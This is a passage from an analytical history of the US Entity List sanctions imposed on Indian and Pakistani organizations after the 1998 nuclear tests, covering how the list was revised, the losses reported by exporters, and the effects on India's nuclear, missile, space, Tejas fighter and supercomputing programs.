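| Space | ISRO headquarters and seven units: tracking network; Inertial Systems Unit; Liquid Propulsion Systems Center; Solid Propellant Space Booster Plant; Space Applications Center; Sriharikota Space Center; Vikram Sarabhai Space Center | SUPARCO |
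| Factories and a research institute | None under a separate heading | Wah Munitions Plant; Wah Chemical Product Plant; People's Steel Mills; Karachi CBW Research Institute |
| State-affiliated and private firms | Bharat Dynamics | Al Technique; Allied Trading; ANZ Importers and Exporters; High Technologies; Lastech Associates; Machinery Master Enterprises; Maple Engineering; Orient Importers and Exporters; Prime International; Technical Services; Tempest Trading; Unique Technical Promoters |

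The shortened list named 16 Indian organizations under four headings and 22 Pakistani organizations in 20 entries, so the difference between the countries was smaller than the number of headings and entries suggests. Both countries' nuclear entries also covered whole categories of plants, which the 1998 list had named individually. This made the list shorter but less clear, since exporters now had to work out whether a buyer was, for example, an ammonia plant beside a heavy-water plant.

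For India, the rule came close to what Congress had asked for. It removed DRDO's headquarters, the remaining ordnance factories and the university departments. The three DAE organizations still on the list were the same three the bureau had listed in 1997, before the tests. Most of the other Indian organizations still listed worked on missiles or rockets.

The bureau removed the fertilizer plants, the soda ash works and the naval base from Pakistan's part of the list. But it tightened the terms for the Karachi institute and the Wah chemical plant. Both had been in the military class, and their suppliers now needed a license even for EAR99 goods.

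Before October, India had 25 entries in the class of state-affiliated and private firms. Afterward, only Bharat Dynamics and Indian Rare Earths remained by name, although the nuclear category still covered power reactors and several ammonia plants. Bharat Electronics, the first Indian company on the list, came off, as did Larsen & Toubro, Godrej & Boyce and Bharat Heavy Electricals. Pakistan had 15 such firms, several of them importers judging by their names, and 12 stayed.

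## Licenses refused, trade lost and costs to exporters

The Entity List cost some American companies sales to India, but the known losses are small. In 1999 companies reported losses from export licensing totaling roughly $21 million, while the United States sold India about $3.4 billion of goods a year. Some of those losses resulted not from the list but from the country-wide refusal of licenses for items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation (NP) or missile technology (MT) reasons. Far more trade depended on government credit, which the Glenn Amendment also cut off.

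### Three measures with different dates

Most estimates of the damage cover three American measures together.

| Measure | When it applied | Trade it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sanctions under the Glenn Amendment | From May 1998; the president waived most of those affecting trade on 1 December 1998 | Projects and purchases that relied on US government credit or international loans |
| Country-wide denial of NP and MT items | From June 1998 for all buyers, until October 2001 | Sensitive items, whoever the buyer was |
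| The new entries on the Entity List | From 19 November 1998; the bureau shortened the list in 2000 and 2001 | Sales to listed organizations, often including ordinary goods |

The freeze on trade credit and the new listings overlapped for only 12 days. The listings applied for the last six weeks of 1998, so trade figures for that year are of little use in measuring their effect.

American exports to India fell by 2.6 percent in 1998, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999), a study for Congress. Exports to all countries fell by 1.3 percent. The Commerce Department had reported a drop of about 11 percent for India in the first eight months, so exports must have risen in the last four months, when the list took effect. In the first quarter of 1999 they were 22 percent higher than a year earlier.

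This growth makes a large loss of total trade unlikely, but it does not show that the listings were harmless. Aircraft were the largest American export to India in the 1990s, and a few deliveries can change a quarter's total. Listed organizations could also have bought less while purchases by other buyers grew.

### Applications before the list

Commerce published licensing figures for fiscal year 1998, which ended on 30 September, seven weeks before the new listings. According to *India and Pakistan*, companies filed 1,008 applications for exports to India, worth $566 million. Officials approved 461 (worth $138 million), refused 211 ($9 million) and returned 677 without a decision. Many of the returned applications were for EAR99 goods that turned out to raise no concern.

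Those outcomes add up to 1,349, more than the number of applications received. Commerce did not explain the difference, but the total may include applications carried over from the previous year.

The refused sales were mostly small, averaging about $43,000, compared with about $300,000 for the approved ones. Officials refused almost a third of the applications they decided, but only about 6 percent of their total value.

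The November listings cannot have caused any of these refusals. Some probably resulted from the denial of NP and MT items after the tests, and others from the 1997 listings of laboratories such as BARC. Officials had also announced in June that they would presume denial for organizations in nuclear or missile work, so they may have refused some sales to organizations they did not name until November.

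The country-wide denial affected little previously licensed trade. In the year before the sanctions, licenses to export the affected items to India were worth less than $10 million, or about 0.3 percent of American exports there. For Pakistan, Commerce estimated the annual loss at $1.3 million.

Licenses of all kinds approved for India in fiscal year 1998 were worth about 4 percent of a year's exports. This figure is only a rough guide to the share of trade that needed a license, since companies do not always ship everything a license allows. About 100 of the applications also involved no shipment to India, because they were for sharing controlled technology with Indian nationals who worked at American companies.

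### What a listing added

A listing could affect much more trade because it could impose a license requirement on ordinary goods. Such a requirement had already produced many applications for exports to Bharat Electronics. Officials reviewed 1,368 applications for exports to the company, worth $146.9 million, between May 1997 and April 1998, according to a Commerce submission to the U.S. International Trade Commission. That is more applications than companies filed for all of India in fiscal year 1998.

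Exporters probably filed most of these applications before October 1997, while even EAR99 goods for Bharat Electronics still needed a license, so the fiscal 1998 figures don't include them. Officials reviewed them with a presumption of approval, so exporters mainly faced paperwork and delay. The November 1998 listings imposed the same license requirement on exports to dozens of Indian companies and laboratories, but usually with a presumption of denial.

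The new listings covered many of India's main buyers of licensed goods. Commerce reported that one unnamed Indian buyer accounted for at least 230 license applications in fiscal year 1998. Most of the other applications, excluding those for Indian nationals in the United States, were for organizations that the bureau later listed. Commerce expected the effect on American exports to be "considerable".

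Pakistan's listed organizations had bought very little under license. In fiscal years 1997 and 1998, officials approved 50 license applications for Pakistan, but only four, worth $407,303 in total, were for organizations later listed. The Commerce Department expected the new controls to have little effect on trade that already needed a license, but it could not predict how they would affect sales of ordinary goods.

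### What exporters reported

The best evidence on sales lost after November 1998 comes from the Trade Commission's study, which the House Ways and Means Committee requested in March 1999. In May and June, Commission staff contacted 269 companies and trade associations, of which 166 never responded and 35 declined to take part. The other 68 took part, and 43 of them said the sanctions had affected them or would do so. The remaining 25 reported no effect.

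The survey cannot support a national estimate because its sample was not random. The staff looked for companies in product categories where exports had fallen, and they included several companies that had been refused licenses. This made the staff more likely to hear about losses. But some companies that never responded may also have lost sales.

The table shows the losses on sales to India that companies blamed on license refusals or export regulations.

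| Companies | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| Three makers of manufacturing machinery | More than $11 million, including over $10 million at one company |
| Four makers or sellers of electronic components | About $5 million |
| Six makers of measuring and testing equipment | $3 million or more |
| A distributor of components | $1 million a year |
| Two engine and aerospace companies | $870,000, plus at least $450,000 a year in future sales |
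| A maker of connectors | At least $250,000 a year |
| Another distributor of components | $240,000 to $360,000 a year |

The losses total roughly $21 million if each annual loss is counted for one year, and a single machinery company accounts for almost half. A few companies also cut jobs. The six makers of measuring and testing equipment together let 12 employees go because of lower exports to India.

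Only some of these losses clearly resulted from the Entity List. Frank Folmsbee, sales manager at the connector maker, Aries Electronics, blamed the list directly when he testified. The first distributor sold resistors, capacitors and connectors, which are mostly ordinary goods, so its trouble most likely arose because a buyer was on the list. The same is probably true of most of the other component sales. Together, the component companies lost about $6.5 million.

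The cause is harder to identify for the machinery and testing equipment. Many machine tools and electronic instruments are NP items, which officials refused to every buyer in India. The $10 million machinery sale might have failed because of the buyer, the item or both, and the Commission did not say which.

The distributor's case also raises doubts about the rule's exception for existing customers, because the distributor lost $1 million a year despite already having a business relationship with its customer. The customer may have been a government laboratory, to which the exception did not apply, or the exception may have worked less well in practice than its wording suggested.

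### Losses that had other causes

Much larger sums depended on American government finance. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees their loans, estimated that the sanctions immediately affected about $500 million of pending exports to India. If the sanctions had lasted, they might have affected another $3.5 billion, according to Morrow and Carriere's *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1999).

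Some of these sales were only delayed. Boeing had to postpone a sale of aircraft to a private Indian airline when the bank stopped lending, but the bank approved the financing in December 1998, after the waiver. The energy company Enron also had to wait to finance the second phase of its power plant at Dabhol. The Entity List did not cause either delay.

American exports to Pakistan fell by $508 million, or 41 percent, in 1998, and wheat accounted for about half of the drop. Wheat shipments had already fallen to zero in March, two months before the tests, although exporters blamed the temporary loss of government credit guarantees. Pakistan was also cutting its imports under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund.

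The Commission also used an economic model to estimate what the sanctions would cost if the government reimposed them in full. It put the annual cost at $161 million for the United States, $320 million for India and $57 million for Pakistan. These figures are too high to use as estimates of the listings' cost. The Commission assumed, for example, that the sanctions would block 73 percent of American electrical and electronic exports to India and 99 percent of iron and steel exports. It thought its assumptions probably overstated the effect.

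The model is more useful for showing how easily India could buy elsewhere. In the model, other countries' electrical and electronic exports to India rose by about 21 percent, and India's total imports of these goods fell by only 2.7 percent. But industry-wide averages may not reflect a laboratory's difficulty in replacing a specialized instrument.

### Why Pakistan's economy suffered more

Morrow and Carriere, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied capital flows, currency reserves and credit ratings rather than trade in goods, and compared Indian and Pakistani share prices with those in the rest of Asia. They did not try to measure the effect on economic output, because sanctions would reduce investment first and output only later.

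Two researchers found that the sanctions had a modest effect on India. Its net capital inflow between April and June 1998 was $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a difference equal to about 1 percent of annual output. But India had enough foreign currency to pay for six months of imports, and it soon raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad. Indian shares fell by 27 percent between the tests and the end of the year, compared with 4 percent in the rest of Asia. The researchers thought the government's economic policies were the main cause and the sanctions a lesser one.

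Pakistan was much more vulnerable because it depended on the IMF. In April 1998 it was still due $1.2 billion of a $1.56 billion IMF loan, and the United States and its allies held up the payments after the tests. Pakistan's foreign currency reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. The open-market price of a dollar rose from 45 rupees in early May to 63 in mid-July. The government made matters worse on 28 May by freezing foreign currency accounts, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home.

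The U.S. International Trade Commission thought the American sanctions had only a small effect on Pakistan, noting that the United States had already cut off most aid in 1990 and that Pakistan's economy grew by 5.4 percent in 1998. But this figure is close to the 5.3 percent that Morrow and Carriere give for the year ending in June 1998, most of which came before the tests. They report growth of 3.1 percent for the following year, about half the government's forecast. Their account of a severe shock is more convincing, although it describes the effect of a coalition of lenders, not of American trade controls.

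The listings could not have caused that shock, which began in May, because Commerce did not publish the names until 13 November. By then the United States had announced that it would support new IMF lending to Pakistan, and Karachi share prices had risen by 10.5 percent in a single day. The IMF paid out another $575 million in January 1999, while all the Pakistani organizations were still listed. India had more than twice as many entries as Pakistan but suffered much less, because it did not need emergency loans.

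### Foreign rivals and cautious buyers

For many exporters, the greater worry was that customers would not come back. One machinery company lost a $100,000 machine sale and $100,000 in spare parts sales. Its Indian customer began looking for parts elsewhere, probably in Japan. Another company had an order worth over $1 million held up before shipment and expected a German competitor to benefit. A distributor of resistors and capacitors named Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea as alternative sources.

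Most companies that did business with India or Pakistan worried about their reputation as reliable suppliers. A maker of testing equipment said some Indian firms had stopped buying from certain American suppliers in retaliation for the sanctions. The US embassy in New Delhi reported that uncertainty was making American companies reluctant to pursue business in India.

It is hard to tell how much business the United States lost in this way. Companies that wanted the sanctions lifted had reason to stress the damage, and the Commission could not measure orders that buyers never placed. Many companies were also thinking of the credit sanctions. A maker of construction equipment, for example, expected European, Japanese, Russian and Chinese rivals to gain, but it was complaining about the loss of government financing.

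The license requirement for spare parts and repairs gave listed buyers a reason to be cautious about buying American equipment. A laboratory that chose a German or Japanese machine instead would probably buy parts from the same supplier for years, even if the United States later took the laboratory off the list.

The Bureau of Export Administration told the Commission that the sanctions had "a rather minimal impact on the U.S. export sector" but a much greater one on some individual companies. The survey supports both points. The connector maker's loss of $250,000 a year made little difference to American trade with India, but the company estimated that the loss eliminated two or three jobs.

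## How India's nuclear, missile and space programs fared under the listings

A supplier that refused to sell an Indian laboratory one part could hold up a whole project. Outlook India's *Was It Happenstance?*, a magazine report on the list's release, quotes an unnamed American diplomatic source who called the list "hostile, sweeping and punitive" and thought it was meant to cripple India's defense-related organizations. Indian defense experts thought the United States wanted to delay Indian projects and keep the country dependent on foreign technology. Indian officials and commentators have since claimed that foreign refusals instead made the programs self-reliant.

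People who make either claim usually treat several restrictions as one. Most of the refusals that Indians remember best did not result from the Entity List, and some came years before the 1998 tests.

| What India could not get | Who refused it, and when | What India used instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian help with heavy-water reactors | Canada, after the 1974 test | Indian versions of the Canadian design | The reactor Canada had left unfinished entered service in 1981 |
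| A Cray XMP-24 supercomputer | The US government, 1987 | The PARAM 8000, assembled in India from British processors | Working machine in 1991 |
| Technology for making cryogenic rocket engines | Russia, under American pressure, 1993 | Ready-made Russian rocket stages, then an Indian engine | First flight with a Russian stage in 2001; first success with an Indian one in 2014 |
| An American company's help with the Tejas fighter's flight controls | The US government, after the 1998 tests | Work by Indian engineers | First flight in January 2001 |
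| Uranium for most of its heavy-water reactors | Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, until September 2008 | Indian ore | A fuel shortage from about 2003 |

The Entity List worked on a smaller scale, making it harder for a listed laboratory to buy an American instrument, computer or spare part. These effects are difficult to trace because a laboratory that made do with an older instrument or bought a Japanese one had little reason to announce it.

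### Reactors built without foreign help

India's nuclear program had few American inputs left to lose in 1998. General Electric had built the country's first two power reactors, which opened at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, in 1969. According to *India-US High Technology Cooperation*, a comment from the Indian defense institute IDSA, American cooperation on nuclear power and space ended after India's 1974 test and the start of its missile program in the early 1980s. Canada, which had designed the reactors India was building in Rajasthan, also withdrew after the 1974 test.

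Other suppliers followed through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that agree on common rules for nuclear trade. The group says it was created in response to India's 1974 explosion (Chaurasiya 2024). In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries that kept any nuclear facilities outside safeguards, except the recognized nuclear-weapon states. India would not open its weapons facilities to inspection, so it could not buy reactors or fuel from the group's members.

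The Canadian design suited a country in this position because it runs on natural uranium, so India did not need enriched fuel from abroad. It does need large amounts of heavy water, in which most of the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) copied and enlarged the design and built plants to make heavy water. India's state auditor later found that the department had stockpiled enough for all the heavy-water reactors planned up to 2020.

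The 1998 listings did not stop this work. Four new heavy-water reactors of 220 megawatts each entered service in 2000. They were late, partly because the inner containment dome of one of them, at Kaiga in southern India, had collapsed during construction in 1994. Also in 2000, the DAE began building two 540-megawatt reactors at Tarapur, then the largest of Indian design. They entered service in 2005 and 2006, when most of India's power reactors were still on the Entity List.

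Later reactors took much longer, although India could by then import far more freely. Construction of the eighth reactor in Rajasthan, a 700-megawatt unit, began in 2011. It was due in December 2016 but reached first criticality, the start of a controlled chain reaction, only on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). That took fifteen years, compared with about six to build the smaller Tarapur reactors under the listings. The comparison is rough because the newer design is bigger and officials ordered safety changes after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it suggests that American trade controls were not the main influence on how fast India built reactors.

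### Kudankulam

On 21 June 1998, less than six weeks after India's first test that year, Russia agreed to build two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, near India's southern tip. The deal revised an agreement that the Soviet Union had signed in 1988, although its timing made it look like a way around the American sanctions. Russia argued that the suppliers' rule of 1992 did not apply because the original agreement predated it, but the United States objected. India accepted safeguards at the site.

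Russia supplied India with large power reactors that Indian industry could not yet build, and with enriched fuel to run them. These did not replace anything the United States had cut off in 1998, because no American company had sold India a reactor since Tarapur.

They were also slow to arrive. Construction began in 2002, but the first reactor didn't enter commercial operation until December 2014, and the second didn't reach full capacity until January 2017. Local protests after Fukushima held up the work for months. World Nuclear News' *Auditor finds deficiencies in Kudankulam 1 and 2 project* reports that the state auditor also criticized how the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, the state company that runs the country's reactors, had handled the project.

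Four more Russian reactors are under construction at Kudankulam. The government expects the first in June 2027, four years late, and the last in March 2030. Turning to Russia had left India dependent on another foreign supplier. A minister's written answer to the upper house of parliament, which Aviation & Defence Universe (2026) reprinted, attributes some of the delay to late Russian deliveries and the war in Ukraine.

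### The uranium shortage

The largest measurable loss from any foreign restriction came from a shortage of reactor fuel. India's heavy-water reactors ran at 80 percent of capacity in 2002–03 but at only 50 percent in 2007–08, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008). The auditor estimated the lost electricity at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees (roughly $1.4 billion at the time). Between 2002 and 2007 the reactors' total capacity grew by almost half, but their output fell by nearly 5 percent.

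Curtis (2007), in *India’s Worsening Uranium Shortage*, a study for the US Energy Department, estimated how much uranium the 14 heavy-water reactors then running needed each year. They could produce 3,580 megawatts of electricity together. Curtis assumed that they would run at 70 percent of capacity if they had enough fuel, that they turned 30 percent of their heat into electricity, and that a tonne of fuel gave 6,700 megawatt-days of heat:

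3,580 × 365 × 0.70 ÷ (0.30 × 6,700) ≈ 455 tonnes a year

Curtis thought India could produce at most 430 tonnes of uranium a year, with 230 from mines and 200 recovered as a byproduct from materials such as the phosphate rock used for fertilizer. The weapons program also needed uranium, which increased the shortfall.

The real shortage was worse than these figures imply. At the 53 percent of capacity that Curtis reported for the first eight months of 2006, the reactors would have used only about 345 tonnes a year. Some of the difference between that and the estimated supply may have gone to weapons. But the supply estimate was probably also too high, since the Indian auditor found that the DAE had produced no uranium from sources other than mines by March 2008.

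The Entity List had nothing to do with this shortage. It restricted American goods, and India could not have bought uranium from Canada or Australia even if all its organizations had been removed from the list. Curtis blamed the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and thought imports were the only lasting solution. The ore in India's working mines contained between 0.03 and 0.06 percent uranium oxide, compared with 14 percent at the Cigar Lake deposit in Canada.

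The auditor blamed the DAE, whose mills could process about a quarter less ore than its mines could produce. In March 2007, 93,472 tonnes of ore were waiting to be milled. The department had applied late for environmental permits for new mines. It had also obtained cabinet approval for four more reactors without making clear that it expected too little fuel for them. The auditor considered the mismatch between mines and mills avoidable and within the department's power to correct.

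These explanations are compatible. The shortage was possible only because India could not import uranium, but better planning would have made it smaller. The auditor went too far in suggesting that Indian ore was enough. The planned reactors would need about 101,600 tonnes of uranium over their lifetimes, and by the auditor's own count India had identified only 71,159 tonnes worth mining, 70 percent of that.

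Later events support Curtis. In September 2008, just after the suppliers lifted their ban for India, the state nuclear company told reporters that its reactors were running at 40 to 42 percent of capacity but could reach 85 to 90 percent with enough fuel, according to Rediff's *NSG waiver good news for India's underutilised N-reactors*. India soon signed contracts with companies in three countries. Business Standard reported that by 2010, only the reactors using imported uranium were running at full capacity. Foreign fuel for its power stations also let India keep more of its own ore for other purposes, including weapons.

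### The fast breeder reactor

The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, on the coast south of Chennai, is a better test of the Entity List. The Indira Gandhi Center for Atomic Research (IGCAR), which designed it, was on the list from June 1997 until 2025, so nearly the whole project took place under a license requirement for American goods.

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses. Its core burns a mixture of plutonium and uranium, and fast neutrons from the core turn the surrounding ordinary uranium into more plutonium. India has little high-grade uranium ore but a lot of thorium, and its planners have wanted breeders since the 1950s as a step toward reactors that run on thorium.

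France had already refused to supply IGCAR with enriched uranium after India's 1974 nuclear test. The uranium was for a smaller test reactor that France had helped design. IGCAR developed a different fuel, a carbide of plutonium and uranium, and started the reactor in 1985.

Work on the larger reactor began in 2004, and the government expected to finish it in September 2010. The DAE began loading fuel in March 2024, and the reactor reached first criticality on 6 April 2026. It was not yet in regular operation that autumn. According to Aaj Tak's Hindi news report *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान* (2026), the company building it said in September that it expected to finish by March 2027, which would be sixteen and a half years late.

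The government has attributed a recent part of the delay to "first of a kind technological issues", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Another delay for India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (2025). This is plausible because the reactor is cooled by liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. France and Japan, neither of which was under an embargo, also had long stoppages at sodium-cooled breeders.

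The listing may still have slowed IGCAR, which needed instruments to test pumps, sensors and welds. But officials did not blame the listing when they explained these delays to parliament, though foreign restrictions were an obvious thing to blame. According to an answer to the lower house in August 2026, reprinted by Aviation & Defence Universe, IGCAR had "nearly 90%" of the reactor's equipment and systems made in India. This is the government's own figure, and the answer does not explain how officials calculated it.

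### Missiles

India's missile program had been under foreign restrictions for a decade before the listings. In 1987 the United States and six allies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members agree to limit exports of missiles and the technology to make them. India first launched the Agni, which could carry a nuclear warhead, in May 1989. Its solid-fuel first stage came from a civilian satellite launcher, and its second stage used liquid fuel.

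On 11 April 1999, less than five months after the new listings took effect, the Defense Research and Development Organization (DRDO) launched the Agni-II. The missile had a range of more than 2,000 km and used solid fuel in both stages, which greatly reduces the preparation needed before firing. Engineers must have built most of it before the listings, so the launch is poor evidence of their effect.

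Later missile tests are better evidence of how the program fared under the listings. DRDO launched the shorter-range Agni-I in January 2002. The first Agni-III, with a range of about 3,000 km, failed in July 2006, and the second succeeded in April 2007. DRDO's main missile laboratory in Hyderabad and its neighbor, Research Centre Imarat, stayed on the Entity List until January 2011, according to a government answer in the Lok Sabha's *Removal of Indian Entities from Blacklist* (2011). India therefore developed the Agni-I and successfully tested the Agni-III while both laboratories were still listed. It tested the Agni-V, with a range of 5,000 km, in April 2012, but much of the work on that missile also came before the removals.

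DRDO's former chief, V. K. Aatre, blamed the missile regime and the 1998 sanctions for long delays. In remarks that the magazine Swarajya reprinted, he said India needed 15 years to develop missile technologies that other countries already had, and that its scientists often had "to reinvent the wheel". But a delay of 15 years must have begun well before 1998, so the older restrictions probably account for most of it.

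Aatre ran the organization whose record he was explaining, and foreign refusals were a convenient excuse for late projects. But his account is more believable than most because he was admitting a weakness. The program also still relied on foreign parts. According to a newspaper report that Swarajya cites, Indian-made content in the missile systems rose only from 30 to 50 percent while A. P. J. Abdul Kalam led DRDO from 1992 to 1999.

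### The Tejas fighter

The clearest interruption in 1998 was to the Light Combat Aircraft, which India had started developing in 1983 and later named the Tejas. The aircraft is deliberately unstable to make it more agile, so a pilot can fly it only with computers that constantly adjust its control surfaces. Indian engineers were developing the software for these computers with the American company Lockheed Martin, and in 1996 they had tested it in the United States on a modified F-16.

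After the tests in May 1998, the American government stopped work on software for India's Tejas fighter at Lockheed Martin's plant in New York State. The Indian engineers there had to go home, and they left equipment behind. They finished and tested the software in India, and the Tejas first flew on 4 January 2001.

The interruption can therefore explain at most 32 months of the delay to the first flight, and probably less, because the software was unfinished in May 1998. The project was already 15 years old by then. The air force did not form its first Tejas squadron until July 2016.

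This was also not an effect of the Entity List. The work was on a combat aircraft, so it most likely fell under the Glenn Amendment's ban on military export licenses, which began six months before the listings.

Indian engineers wrote the missing software in under three years, but in two decades they did not develop a suitable engine for the Tejas. The prototypes flew with General Electric engines that India had obtained before the tests. DRDO had been developing an Indian engine, the Kaveri, since 1989, but it did not produce enough thrust, and the government separated it from the Tejas program in 2008. India bought more General Electric engines once the United States allowed it, and ordered another 99 in 2021.

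### Supercomputers

Eleven years before the tests, the United States refused to let the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore buy a Cray XMP-24 supercomputer. American officials feared that others would use it to design weapons, and they approved only a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting in New Delhi.

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune to build an alternative. Its engineers linked many cheap processors and divided each calculation among them, rather than copying the Cray, which relied on a few very fast, custom-designed processors. Their PARAM 8000, completed in 1991, used chips from the British company Inmos.

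The Bhabha Atomic Research Center (BARC) took the same approach with its ANUPAM computers, which it built from standard Intel processors. This mattered for weapons simulations because BARC's listing made it hard for an American company to sell it a fast computer, while traders sold the mass-produced processors all over the world.

The controls on computers were also becoming less effective for technical reasons. The November 1998 rule set stricter conditions for machines above 2,000 MTOPS, and by about 2000 a single desktop processor could reach that speed. A laboratory with enough programmers could link dozens of such processors. A purchased supercomputer would still have saved it effort, because dividing programs efficiently among processors takes time and some calculations are hard to split.

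C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, capable of 100 billion calculations per second (100 gigaflops), in March 1998, two months before the tests. It unveiled the PARAM Padma, about ten times as fast, in December 2002. The gap between these machines was somewhat longer than the gaps between earlier ones, but the difference is too small to show whether sanctions had an effect.

Both later machines used American processors, from Sun Microsystems and IBM respectively. C-DAC had learned to design a supercomputer, write its software and connect its parts, but neither it nor any other Indian organization had learned to make the chips.

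### The cryogenic engine

The Indian Space Research Organization (ISRO) had its most serious dispute with the United States over a cryogenic rocket engine. This type of engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which are gases unless kept extremely cold. It gives more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical rocket engines, so it can lift heavy communications satellites toward the high orbits they use.

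In January 1991 ISRO agreed to buy liquid-hydrogen rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States considered this a violation of the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines and imposed sanctions on both organizations in May 1992. Indian officials objected that the engine was poorly suited to a weapon. A military missile must be ready to fire at short notice, and liquid hydrogen cannot stay in the tanks for long.

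In 1993 Russia gave way and withheld the technology for making the rocket stages, though it still sold India complete stages, seven in the end. ISRO began developing its own version of the engine in 1994 and used the Russian stages on its new Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which first flew in April 2001.

The Indian engine first flew in April 2010, but a fuel pump stopped working and the rocket fell into the sea. The engine succeeded on 5 January 2014, about 20 years after the project began. The Liquid Propulsion Systems Centre, the ISRO unit that led the work, was on the Entity List from November 1998 until January 2011.

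The listing may account for some of those 20 years, since engineers needed special materials and test equipment. The 1993 refusal must have mattered more. ISRO had lost the drawings and training it had paid for, and had to work out for itself how to build a pump that spins very fast at about −250°C. The Russian stages reduced the practical effect of this delay because the rocket could fly without an Indian engine.

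### A launch center on the list

The rest of the space program did well in these years. ISRO's smaller rocket, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, flew 13 times between 1999 and 2010 without a failure. Throughout that period, the Entity List included the Vikram Sarabhai Space Centre, which developed the rocket, and the launch center at Sriharikota, north of Chennai.

On 22 October 2008 this rocket launched Chandrayaan-1, India's first mission to the Moon. The spacecraft's instruments included two from the United States, a radar and a mineral mapper. Data from the mapper helped scientists find traces of water on the lunar surface. American officials had let this equipment go to a launch center that the Commerce Department still listed for its connection with missiles.

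Officials could license such exports, and by 2008 the two governments had agreed to cooperate in space. Engineers also assembled the spacecraft at ISRO's satellite center, which was not listed. NASA wanted this mission to succeed, but an ordinary supplier of valves to the same launch center could not count on such support, so the flight does not show that listed units could buy freely.

On 30 July 2025, NASA relied on a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic stage to launch NISAR, a radar satellite it had built with ISRO to measure small movements of land and ice. The United States had spent part of the 1990s trying to keep India from getting the technology for such a stage.

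American missile rules still restricted trade with India's space companies twelve years after ISRO's units came off the list. In *What Does the United States’ MTCR Policy Reform Mean for India’s Space Sector?*, Bhandari (2023) expected Indian companies to benefit from a change in how the United States applied the Missile Technology Control Regime.

### How much delay

The best-known study of the question, Baskaran's *The impact of export controls on indigenous technology development* (2000), argued that export controls had caused "only small delays" to India's space program. It held that controls do much more harm to a country still learning the basics of a technology than to one with experience. India had put its own satellite into orbit in 1980, seven years before the Missile Technology Control Regime began, so in this view the controls came too late to do serious harm.

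Baskaran presented this paper in June 2000, before the GSLV had flown and more than 13 years before the Indian cryogenic engine worked. "Small delays" now looks too optimistic for that engine, but the argument about timing fits the later record well. ISRO had little experience with cryogenic engines in 1993 and needed two decades to make one work, whereas it had already mastered the smaller rocket and flew it without difficulty. The argument also fits DRDO's failure with the Kaveri engine, which was in a field new to DRDO.

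If this argument is right, the 1998 listings probably had a small effect, because most of the organizations they named were decades old and India had already learned to build reactors, nuclear devices, satellites and ballistic missiles. Listing the same laboratories in the 1960s, when the United States was helping to set up India's first rocket range and power reactors, could have done far more harm.

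Domestic mismanagement is the main rival explanation for the delays. *Flunking atomic audits* (2012), an article in the journal *Economic and Political Weekly*, describes government audits that documented late and over-budget projects at several nuclear facilities. The programs that the United States restricted most were also among the most secretive in the Indian government and received little outside review, so poor management and foreign refusals often affected the same project.

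It is therefore impossible to give a single number of lost years. The Tejas lost up to 32 months before its first flight, and the loss of the Russian technology delayed an Indian-made cryogenic engine by probably a decade or more. Neither delay began with the Entity List. The evidence indicates that the listings themselves added expense and inconvenience at many laboratories, but no major Indian project's delay can be traced mainly to them.

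### Self-reliance

Baskaran also argued that the controls encouraged self-reliance by compelling India to plan its own technology carefully, and that they may have made India less vulnerable to later controls. Some evidence supports this. India built its own heavy-water plants, large reactors and cryogenic engines after other countries refused to supply them, and C-DAC would probably not have existed without the dispute over the Cray.

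But Indian leaders wanted self-reliance long before other countries refused them technology. The atomic energy program aimed from early on to produce all its basic materials at home. India also developed some technology that it could easily have bought. Ford Aerospace, an American company, built the country's first series of INSAT communications satellites, which went into orbit between 1982 and 1990. ISRO built the next series, starting with a 1992 launch, although the United States had not cut off the supply. Foreign refusals gave such projects urgency and political support, but they were not the only reason for them.

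India's programs did not become fully self-reliant. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), an Indian policy study, treats a country's ability to withstand such restrictions as dependent on both its own capabilities and its alternative partners. India needed both. It bought reactors and rocket stages from Russia and used British and American chips in its computers. Depending on foreign partners also carried risks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that the war could harm ISRO's ability to develop technology at low cost.

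When they had a choice, Indian officials preferred access to foreign technology and fuel over isolation. In March 2011 the government told parliament that coming off the Entity List should help ISRO and DRDO in their high-technology work, although neither had yet begun any business with American agencies as a result. In 2009, a year after the suppliers lifted their ban, the state nuclear company aimed for 60,000 megawatts by 2032, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. Two-thirds would come from light-water reactors, the type India was buying from Russia, and the new reactors would use imported uranium.

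India has fallen far short of these plans. It had 8,780 megawatts of nuclear capacity in August 2026, less than half of what the DAE had once promised for 2020, so access to foreign suppliers did not bring rapid growth either. India also still depends on them for fuel, and buys the uranium its own mines can't supply from Kazakhstan, Russia, Uzbekistan and Canada, which had cut off supplies after 1974. News Arena India reported in August 2026 that a parliamentary committee had estimated that India's future heavy-water reactors would need about 5,400 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, of which Indian mines could supply about 30 percent.

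## Pakistan's suppliers, front companies and continued listing

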